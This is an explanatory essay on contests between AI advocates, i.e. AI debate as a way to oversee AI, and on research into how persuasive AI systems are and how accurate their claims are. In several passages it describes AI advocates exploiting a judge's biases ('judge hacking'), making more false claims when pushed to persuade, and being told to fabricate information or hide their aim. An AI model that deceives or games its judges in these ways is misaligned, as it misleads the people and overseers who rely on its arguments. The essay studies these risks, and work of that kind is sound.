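# Truth and persuasive skill in contests between AI advocates

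## What is a contest between AI advocates, and how would we know that truth had won?

In a contest between AI advocates, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and someone who cannot easily check the answer decides which to believe. Researchers in AI safety proposed such contests in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Other writers have since suggested them for public life, where voters and officials may have to judge institutions that run on AI. The proposal only makes sense if the true answer has some advantage, because otherwise the system that argues better will win.

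Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit. The system draws on several hundred facts about each claimant, and few people even inside the agency can follow how it combines them. A rumour spreads that it rejects too many people from one side of the city. The agency's AI advocate argues that the system is fair and cites refusal rates and audits. A tenants' group has its own AI advocate, which argues that the system is biased and also cites figures. The citizens listening have little time and no training in statistics, but they have to decide which advocate to believe.

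The first half of this story resembles a real case. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, recalls that the Dutch government used automated systems to track welfare benefits with very little human involvement. More than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, and the affair helped lead to the government's resignation in 2021. Sorota complains that nobody can cross-examine an algorithm. The tenants' advocate is an attempt to do this on citizens' behalf.

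### Where the proposal comes from

The reasoning is older than computers. Common-law courts let each side hire an advocate and leave the verdict to jurors who may know nothing about the subject. Defenders of free speech have a looser version, the marketplace of ideas, in which opinions compete and the better ones last. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting in a 1919 US Supreme Court case, wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power to win acceptance in that market. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes a similar faith among AI engineers and scholars of deliberation, who expect many different points of view to solve hard problems through debate or something like a market. Taken literally, though, Holmes's test leaves no way to say that the wrong idea won, so anyone studying these contests needs another way of knowing what is true.

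*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the courtroom idea into a method for training AI. Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate their output, which breaks down once the raters cannot tell good work from bad. The paper instead proposes a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then picks the agent that said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both improve by playing against copies of themselves, as chess and Go programs do.

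All of this rests on the premise that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call the premise empirical, meaning that it may hold in some settings and fail in others. A disputed number illustrates the case for it. Suppose the agency's advocate says the system wrongly refused 900 of last year's 80,000 claims, when the real figure is 4,000. The tenants' advocate asks for a separate count for each half of the files. If the total is false, at least one half-count must also be false, and the tenants' advocate points to it. They split that half in the same way, and after about seventeen splits they are arguing over a single file, which a citizen can open and read. The liar has to defend a false count at every step, while the opponent only has to point to it, and nobody has to read the other 79,999 files. Irving and colleagues give the same argument for counting prime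 numbers, and connect it to a theorem about which problems a weak judge could settle by listening to two perfect players.

As they also mention, the evidence that the advocates reveal has to be genuine. Two advocates can argue forever about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin, and the seventeen splits prove nothing if the agency can edit its files.

The 2018 experiment used images instead of language. Two programs were given an image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which received no other information. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the competing programs chose the six pixels, it picked the honest program's answer for 88.9% of the images. That is a big improvement, but the programs could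 not fake pixels, and the classifier had no opinions they could flatter.

In the original 2018 game, neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer if they think it is right. Later work has mostly dropped this feature. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, as Irving and colleagues did with their digits, on the grounds that if the honest side beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy. An AI advocate in this sense is a system with an assigned or paid-for side, whether or not that side is true. Assigned sides are also more realistic for the benefits agency, which will not pay for an advocate that concedes.

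Writers on democracy later put the idea to a different use. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, proposes that elected assemblies consult large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) instead of human experts. A model might mislead an assembly by carefully selecting correct statements, so Špecián suggests having several models debate one another in front of the members. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a darker scenario, in which governments rely so heavily on AI that citizens can hardly understand or criticise what they do, and any review of the machines "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". Its proposed remedies include AI delegates that speak for people's interests and a requirement that humans be able to understand AI outputs.

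*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that such delegates may help at the margin, but that states and corporations, which coordinate better, will still gain power relative to individuals. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that getting people to trust the right truth-finding tools will eventually be harder than building good ones. That would still leave the citizens with no obvious way to choose between two advocates.

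### The worry that the better talker wins

In Plato's *Gorgias*, an orator boasts that he could beat a doctor if the two competed before the assembly to be chosen as the city's doctor. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the modern version of this worry, that misleading arguments may allow "a compelling lie" to defeat the correct answer in some debates.

Irving and colleagues wondered whether a judge who already believes a falsehood will listen to anyone who contradicts it. They also admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They thought making the contest less competitive would not obviously help, because two agents that could earn a reward together might settle on the same consistent-sounding lie.

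An advocate can also win by learning what mistakes its judge tends to make and exploiting them, whatever the merits of its case. For example, if a citizen judging the contest trusts any claim with a decimal point in it, an advocate that notices this can win by adding decimals to its claims. We call this judge exploitation; Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call it judge hacking.

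### Changing minds, getting it right and dividing the audience

Researchers compare two set-ups. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers before one judge, who may be a person, a group or another AI model. In a consultancy, the judge hears a single advocate. The experimenters ensure that its answer is right half the time, so a judge who always accepts it is also right half the time. Consultancy represents the ordinary situation of asking one AI adviser that may or may not be right. This baseline comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an early set of experiments with human judges.

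Judges already have opinions when a debate begins. Some of the citizens have a cousin who lost her benefit, and some think that people who complain about the agency are habitual complainers. A judge's prior belief is what the judge believed before hearing any argument. Carro and colleagues record it before the debate starts, because otherwise they couldn't tell a judge who already knew the answer from one who learned it from the debate.

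Experimenters also ask judges how sure they are. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the judge is right, so a well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure on many questions gets about nine in ten of them right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and they reflect accuracy as well as calibration. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report a score of 0.335 for judges who had heard a single consultant, which is worse than the 0.25 those judges would have scored by saying "50%" every time.

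A contest might change what judges believe, make their beliefs more accurate, or bring an audience closer together or push it apart. An invented case with ten judges shows how much these effects can differ. Suppose the benefits system really is biased. Five citizens in the north of the city hear only the tenants' advocate, and five in the south hear only the agency's.

| Judge | Part of city | Advocate argues | Belief before | Belief after | Right before? | Right after? |
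|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | Biased (true) | Biased | Biased | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | North | Biased (true) | Biased | Biased | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | North | Biased (true) | Fair | Biased | No | Yes |
| 4 | North | Biased (true) | Fair | Biased | No | Yes |
| 5 | North | Biased (true) | Fair | Fair | No | No |
| 6 | South | Fair (false) | Biased | Biased | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | South | Fair (false) | Biased | Fair | Yes | No |
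| 8 | South | Fair (false) | Biased | Fair | Yes | No |
| 9 | South | Fair (false) | Fair | Fair | No | No |
| 10 | South | Fair (false) | Fair | Fair | No | No |

The share of judges who agree with the advocate they heard doubles, from four in ten to eight in ten. But five judges were right before and five are right after, so the persuasion has not improved accuracy overall. Belief in bias rises from 40% to 80% in the north of the city and falls from 60% to 20% in the south, so the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 60. This is opinion polarisation, a growing distance between groups' views. Affective polarisation, growing dislike between the groups, would need a separate question, since people can disagree more without disliking each other more. Agreement between the groups would not show that they were right, because if the whole city had heard only the agency's advocate,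 north and south might well have ended up closer together but wrong.

Real sessions can produce results similar to those in the table. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, and had them judge factual claims about the disease. Over 448 consultancy sessions, judges changed their answer in 34.8% of the sceptics' sessions and 38.3% of the mainstream group's. Overall accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, because the changes for better and for worse nearly cancelled out. Debate did better in the same study. The judges were paid volunteers who spent about eleven minutes on a claim that did not affect their rent, so the exact rates may not carry over to a dispute about benefits. But in any setting, people can be persuaded without becoming better informed overall, because correct and incorrect changes can offset each other.

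### Truth advantage and skill gap

In the table, each side's advocate won over two people, whether or not its case was true. Accuracy would have gone up only if the true case had won over more people than the false one. The truth advantage is how much more often an advocate wins with the true answer than with the false one when both advocates are equally skilled. The skill gap is the difference in persuasive ability between the two advocates, whichever side each argues. If the agency pays for the best model available and the tenants' group uses a free one, there is a skill gap, and it would remain if they swapped sides.

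Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it is stronger in the hands of whoever is right. Storytelling is symmetric, since a health institute can film a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. The essay grants that logic works this way only in ideal conditions, with charitable and intelligent people on both sides, and that such conditions may never occur. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI under the name "asymmetric persuasion", which compares how good a system is at persuading people of true things with how good it is at persuading them of anything. It also notes that it is easier to measure whether a system persuades people than whether it persuades them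 of something true. A developer who trains on what is easy to measure will therefore tend to get a persuasive system, but not necessarily a truthful one.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) includes a simple way to measure the effects of skill and truth separately. To measure skill, the experimenters have two different systems debate the same questions twice, swapping sides, and count which one wins more overall. Because of the swap, answers that are easier to defend help both systems equally. To measure the effect of truth, they have a system debate an identical copy of itself and count how often the judge picks the correct answer. Both sides are equally skilled, so any score reliably above half must come from the truth or from what the judge already knew.

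Much of what follows depends on whether the truth advantage is larger than the skill gap. If the truth advantage is big, the tenants can win with the weaker advocate as long as they are right. If there is hardly any, the side with more money wins. *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna, 2025) raises a similar worry, that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the arguments the public hears. Irving and colleagues deal with the skill gap by having copies of one system argue against each other, since an advocate that is much stronger than its opponent, Bob, "may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute". In the benefits dispute, the two sides don't have to use the same system.

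### Why the questions have known answers

An experimenter has to know the right answer to tell whether judges became more accurate. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people have never heard of. Other experimenters give the advocates a story to read and show the judge only the argument about it. Irving and colleagues had recommended this last approach, which replaces an advocate that thinks better than the judge with one that only knows more.

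This is sensible, but it leaves out much of what citizens argue about. In the benefits case, there may be no answer key. The advocates may not know the answer either, and a system whose best estimate is wrong can argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) raises this difficulty for the 2018 premise.

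People may also disagree about what "fair" means. One citizen may call the system fair if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group of claimants. Another may call it fair if a fraud flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the claimant belongs to. When fraud is more common in one group than another, no imperfect system can meet both definitions. Two advocates could therefore agree on every figure in the files and still disagree about bias, and however many times they split the question, they would not reach a file that settles it. Irving and colleagues conceded that someone might believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Špecián goes further and rejects an "accuracy only" view of advice, because an adviser always has to choose what to stress and how to frame it, and those choices involve values. He prefers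 to add dissenting opinions to the advice so that people can see its assumptions.

One side can have an advantage in a contest between AI advocates even when the question has no correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* covers debates between AI models on subjective questions. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior leanings, even though their arguments against those leanings were rated higher in side-by-side comparisons of quality. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a public argument about what fairness ought to mean could tilt towards whatever view the advocates' developers had trained into them, even if neither side said anything false.

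## How persuasive are AI systems, and how accurate is what they say?

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from studies of questions with no established correct answer. Researchers ask people what they think of a policy, have an AI system argue for it, and then ask again. Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, led two large studies of this kind. The first, published in *Science* in December 2025, is about what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. The second, from 2026, compares AI systems with human experts, including champion debaters. Both teams also checked the persuaders' factual claims.

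In both studies, each participant heard only one advocate, as in a consultancy, and opinions about the monarchy can't be scored as right or wrong. The results therefore don't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. They do show how much skill an AI advocate would bring to a contest, and how using that skill affects the accuracy of what it says.

### How the researchers measured persuasion

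*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Each participant answered three questions about a political statement, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. Most then talked for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for the statement, while a control group did not. Everyone then answered the three questions again. The statements covered 707 issues, from housing to national security.

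The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between the people who talked to a model and the control group, adjusted for their initial agreement. It averaged 9.4 percentage points. This does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 30 to 40 on the scale still opposes the policy. People who disagreed at the start moved more, about 15 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by AI.

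### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that bigger models were only modestly more persuasive, though many people had expected them to be much more so. They measured size by the amount of computation used to train a model, and ten times as much computation was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion.

Post-training made a bigger difference. This is the further training developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of text, usually to make it more helpful. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers attributed to new post-training. They estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would have added only 3.19 points.

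The team also tried training models specifically to persuade. Having them imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which could be chance. The team had more success with a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would persuade people. The chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose the one to send. This added 2.32 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only 0.63 for the leading commercial ones. The method made a small open model, Llama-8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the benefits dispute, the tenants' group could perhaps afford to run something like this, but someone would first have to collect thousands of conversations.

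Persuasiveness also depended on the models' instructions. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts. The simplest told it to "be as persuasive as possible". Others asked for stories, for appeals to the listener's moral values, or for deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. The information prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, was the most effective, at about 27% more persuasive than the simplest prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did poorly. Personalisation added less than half a point on average.

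The information prompt does not make every model more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt on two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The first experiment, with 12,988 participants, showed no overall gain. The prompt slightly raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4, from 18.5 to 19.2 points, but cut that of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7. (These points measure the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they are not comparable with the British ones.) Two issues is a small sample, but the result is a reason to doubt that telling a model to use more facts always makes it more persuasive.

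### Claim density

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims an advocate makes in one conversation. In the British experiments, the factors that made models more persuasive also tended to raise their claim density. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among models with the developers' own post-training.

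The evidence linking the number of claims to persuasion is correlational. The researchers randomly assigned each participant's chatbot a prompt, so they can conclude that the information prompt caused more persuasion, but they did not randomize how many claims the chatbot made. A chatbot told to use facts probably writes differently in other ways. It may sound more expert or spend fewer words on pleasantries, and either could account for some of the persuasion. The figure of 0.30 describes a pattern across conditions, and adding one more statistic to a message might not change anyone's view by that much.

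### More claims, and more of them wrong

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and check their accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 of the messages. Their accuracy scores correlated closely with GPT-4o's (0.84), although all 198 messages came from a single model.

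By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. The figure was much lower for some of the most persuasive combinations of model and prompt. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by GPT-4o (March 2025) were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. With the same prompt, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive came with a drop in accuracy of about 12.5 percentage points.

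The researchers then picked out the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points. The chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the study. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

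The same data give little evidence that lying makes AI systems more persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

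This second test is limited because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the experiment compared two chatbots that were about equally unreliable. It shows that telling this model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but it is little evidence of how persuasive a chatbot that lied constantly would be. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that inaccuracy tended to rise with persuasive power, but that the researchers never claimed inaccurate information was more persuasive.

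A more likely explanation is that a model pressed for more facts runs out of ones it can state reliably. If so, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy should shrink as models improve. There is some sign that it has. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with the same information prompt and fact-checking method. The model made about two claims per message, nearly three times the average in the earlier experiments, and 95.7% of its 12,681 claims counted as accurate. More than half of the remaining claims scored exactly 50, and only about 2% of all claims scored 20 or below. The chatbot was still persuasive. Participants who saw no warning label moved 12.6 points towards its position over the conversation.

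Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model on 60 issues, chosen because people's views on them had shifted a lot in the earlier experiments. They do not claim to have overturned the 2025 finding. Still, it is hard to see how persuasion could require inaccuracy if this chatbot persuaded people so well without it. The 2025 experiments also provide slight evidence for this, since training by imitation made models 4.89 points more accurate without making them more or less persuasive.

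Checking claims one at a time also misses misleading omissions. The benefits agency's advocate could correctly quote a low refusal rate for the whole city without mentioning the higher rate in the north. Every claim would pass, but the omission would still mislead the citizens.

### AI against expert humans

If facts are what persuade people, an AI system has an advantage over any human because it can produce them much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, using four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each listener discussed one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, by text with either a person or an AI system. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and listeners were not told which kind of partner they had.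 The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all used the information prompt. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary survey participants and kept roughly the best tenth. They hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had around 10,000 persuasive conversations. The third group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Every one of them had got to the semifinals or further in a big international contest. The debaters voted on which ten proposals to use and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best performers could win £1,000.

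| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching in the last row, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI system would have written at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which may be due to chance. Even the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

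Coaching the debaters had not eliminated the AI systems' lead, but holding the AI systems to about the debaters' length and speed did. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to do it, while the AI systems had written 294 words and started replying in less than a second. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI systems and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

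The slowed-down AI systems also made fewer claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Listeners rated their arguments nearly 12 points weaker and said they had learned less by a similar margin. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that much of AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, average claim density explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

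This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the 2025 experiments, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. It is still indirect, since short, slow messages differ from long, fast ones in more than the number of claims, and the 89% comes from a few group averages. The theory also fits poorly with the coached debaters' tie against an AI system that made about 12 claims per conversation. The debaters gained about 1.6 claims per conversation, and if that was a 54% increase, they were making between four and five. They seem to have persuaded more with each claim, but lost to the unrestricted systems because they made fewer claims.

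Extra claims also seem to add less persuasive effect once there are many of them. The unrestricted systems made about 25 more claims than the slowed-down ones and gained 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, which is a little over half the rate in the 2025 experiments.

Some of the AI systems' advantage may come from the rules. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can use prepared answers. A professional campaigner would normally have paragraphs ready to send. This is a bigger concern here than in most experiments because the AI systems' advantage appears to have come from speed and volume. The researchers also note that the persuaders were strangers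 to the listeners, and that someone the listeners already knew and trusted might do better.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Results varied widely between studies, and interactive conversations were more persuasive than single messages. The newer experiments used long conversations and newer models, so they do not necessarily contradict its finding. Chen and colleagues also found an AI advantage with newer models. On the immigration question, a chatbot won over 20.3% more of the audience, compared with 13.5% for a campaign video, though the videos lasted a minute at most and viewers could not reply.

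### From opinions to donations

In the fourth experiment, listeners talked with either an AI system or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that the AI system raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.4 pence.

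In this experiment, the AI system was instructed to explain what a donation would concretely achieve, instead of being given the general information prompt, because earlier experiments had found that giving people a lot of information about an issue was better at changing their opinions than at getting them to act. An advocate might therefore win an argument about housing benefit without getting anyone to attend a protest. Giving away a pound of someone else's money is also a small sacrifice, and the researchers say the results might differ for larger donations or votes. The canvassers also had to type, although their experience was in talking to people.

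### Do listeners notice false claims?

In the 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Listeners mostly could not tell which persuaders were inaccurate. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and listeners' sense that their partner had lied to them was 0.05, which accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation.

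Together with the 2025 results, this suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones when nobody challenges them. If true claims are scarce or slow to find, an advocate that aims only to win has little reason to be careful. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, goes further in his comments to Science Media Centre Spain, arguing that participants responded to the quantity of arguments and not their quality, and that truth becomes secondary. His conclusion goes a little beyond the data, since most of the claims people heard were accurate and nobody randomly varied how many were false.

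The correlation of 0.05 has the same weakness. Persuaders who make more errors may differ in other ways, such as writing more smoothly, which could hide any loss of persuasiveness caused by the errors. To test whether truth helps, an experimenter has to give the same advocate a true case and a false one. These studies also had no opponent to tell listeners which claims to doubt, a role the 2018 proposal gives to the second advocate.

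People become more resistant when they know what an advocate is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some of their 1,500 participants a label saying that the chatbot was AI. The label made no difference, possibly because nearly everyone had already worked that out. Other participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their shift in opinion fell by about half, to 6.3 points. A debate judge knows from the start that each advocate has a side to defend, so persuasion may have smaller effects in contests than when it is undisclosed. The reduction in contests may be less than half, though, because the participants who saw the instructions also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim.

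### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained after one month. The November revision of the 2026 study added a longer follow-up, in which the researchers asked their listeners the same questions again in September 2026. After a median of ten months, the effect of the AI conversations in the first two experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effects of the human persuaders had also mostly faded. Listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then the researchers could detect no effect on how much they gave. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight.

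Moving someone's opinion by ten points also may not change what they do in an election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes related experiments in which chatbots made people feel warmer towards the presidential candidate they opposed but seldom changed how they planned to vote. Undecided voters might be easier to persuade.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that, outside experiments, few people will spend 14 minutes discussing pension policy with a chatbot without being paid. Their study and the one by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues included only UK adults who had signed up for paid surveys. Quattrociocchi thinks the experiments probably underestimate the effect rather than overestimate it, because people encounter these systems every day in search engines and messaging apps. No one has yet tested whether the effects of repeated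 conversations accumulate.

The fading hardly matters for a judge who gives a verdict as soon as the advocates finish, as a jury does. But the citizens in the benefits dispute might not vote until the following year. These figures suggest that about six-sevenths of the effect of a single conversation would be gone by then, so an advocate would have to keep talking to the citizens to keep their support.

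## Does fitting an argument to the listener make it more persuasive?

An advocate that keeps talking to the same people can learn a lot about them. In the benefits dispute, the agency has an advantage from the start because it already holds several hundred facts about each claimant. Its AI advocate could tell a pensioner how the system protects pensioners, and tell a taxpayer how much fraud it catches. Using information about a listener to fit an argument to them is called personalisation. Political campaigns call it microtargeting and have a lot of confidence in it. Experiments with AI systems mostly find that it adds little, although people often cite one of them for the opposite conclusion.

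### GPT-4 against human debaters

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 Americans through a paid-study website to debate either another participant or GPT-4. Participants reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent could see these answers, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use them to make its arguments more convincing.

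The platform gave each pair one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would defend. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and afterwards rated the proposition again. The table compares each group with participants whose opponent was a human who knew nothing about them.

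| Opponent | Saw personal data? | Change in odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure is a rise in the odds, not in the number of people who changed their minds. Suppose half the people who faced an uninformed human ended up above a given level of agreement, which is odds of one to one. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.81 to one, so about 64% would end up above that level. In a simpler analysis, the informed GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than uninformed humans did.

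Only the estimate in the last row of the table is clearly different from zero. Without personal data, GPT-4 may have been no better than the human debaters. Human debaters who had the data did slightly worse than those who didn't, though this could be chance. Those with the data had only a few minutes to read it and work it into an argument.

The 81.2% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with the data to humans without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that result in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. GPT-4 with the data had 48.7% higher odds than GPT-4 without it, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%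 (P = 0.07). They now accept that this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, still gives the larger number, 81.2%, incorrectly as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Its own experiment used only personalised persuasive texts, so it can't show whether personalisation made any difference.

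### The British estimate

The large UK experiments directly compared chatbots that had information about the listener with chatbots that did not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that the information added 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about a twentieth.

The researchers tried three ways to fit the chatbot's arguments to the listener. The simplest was to add the listener's starting score on the issue, and their written explanation of it, to the chatbot's prompt. For the second, they trained models on a set of conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine further facts about the listener, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The third gave all of this information to the reward model that chose the chatbot's replies.

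Across eleven combinations of experiment, model type and training, the estimated effect of fitting an argument to the listener ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points, and only four estimates were statistically significant. The two largest came from open models whose replies were chosen by an informed reward model. The same method added only 0.35 points with commercial models in the last experiment.

### Why the results differ

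Most of the apparent conflict disappears when the comparison group is the same, which means comparing the British figure with the corrected 48.7% rather than the 81.2%. The outcomes still differ, because the 48.7% is a change in odds and the British figure is a change in average agreement on a 100-point scale. By a rough conversion, a gain as large as the British one would raise the odds by only a few per cent. That is inside Salvi and colleagues' interval, but so are effects many times larger. With 150 people in each GPT-4 group, they were unlikely to detect an effect as small as the British one, and chance could easily have made a small effect look big.

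Personalisation may also have been more useful in Salvi and colleagues' set-up because they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. An advocate with so little room has to choose its points well, while a chatbot that can write several paragraphs over ten turns can cover most of the points that might matter to somebody. The researchers suspect that the personal data affected which issues GPT-4 raised, because they found no difference in writing style between the versions with and without it.

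The kind of data used suggests the opposite. Knowing why someone opposes a policy ought to be more useful than knowing their age and employment status, yet the British chatbots gained little from it. Perhaps the chatbots without this information soon caught up, since people tend to give their reasons when they argue. If so, the 0.43 measures only the benefit of knowing about the listener in advance, and adapting to the listener during the conversation could help much more.

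Unlike the British participants, Salvi and colleagues' participants also had to argue for an assigned side. They tended to drift towards that side, except when they faced the informed GPT-4. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from stopping people from persuading themselves, which would matter less for a judge who only listens.

### Tailored messages

Experiments with single messages have also had mixed results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's data as they took a survey, so that it could tailor political messages to them. Overall, the tailored messages were not reliably more persuasive than the untailored ones. Teeny and Matz warned against reading this as proof that AI can't personalise effectively, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and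 Matz*. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage.

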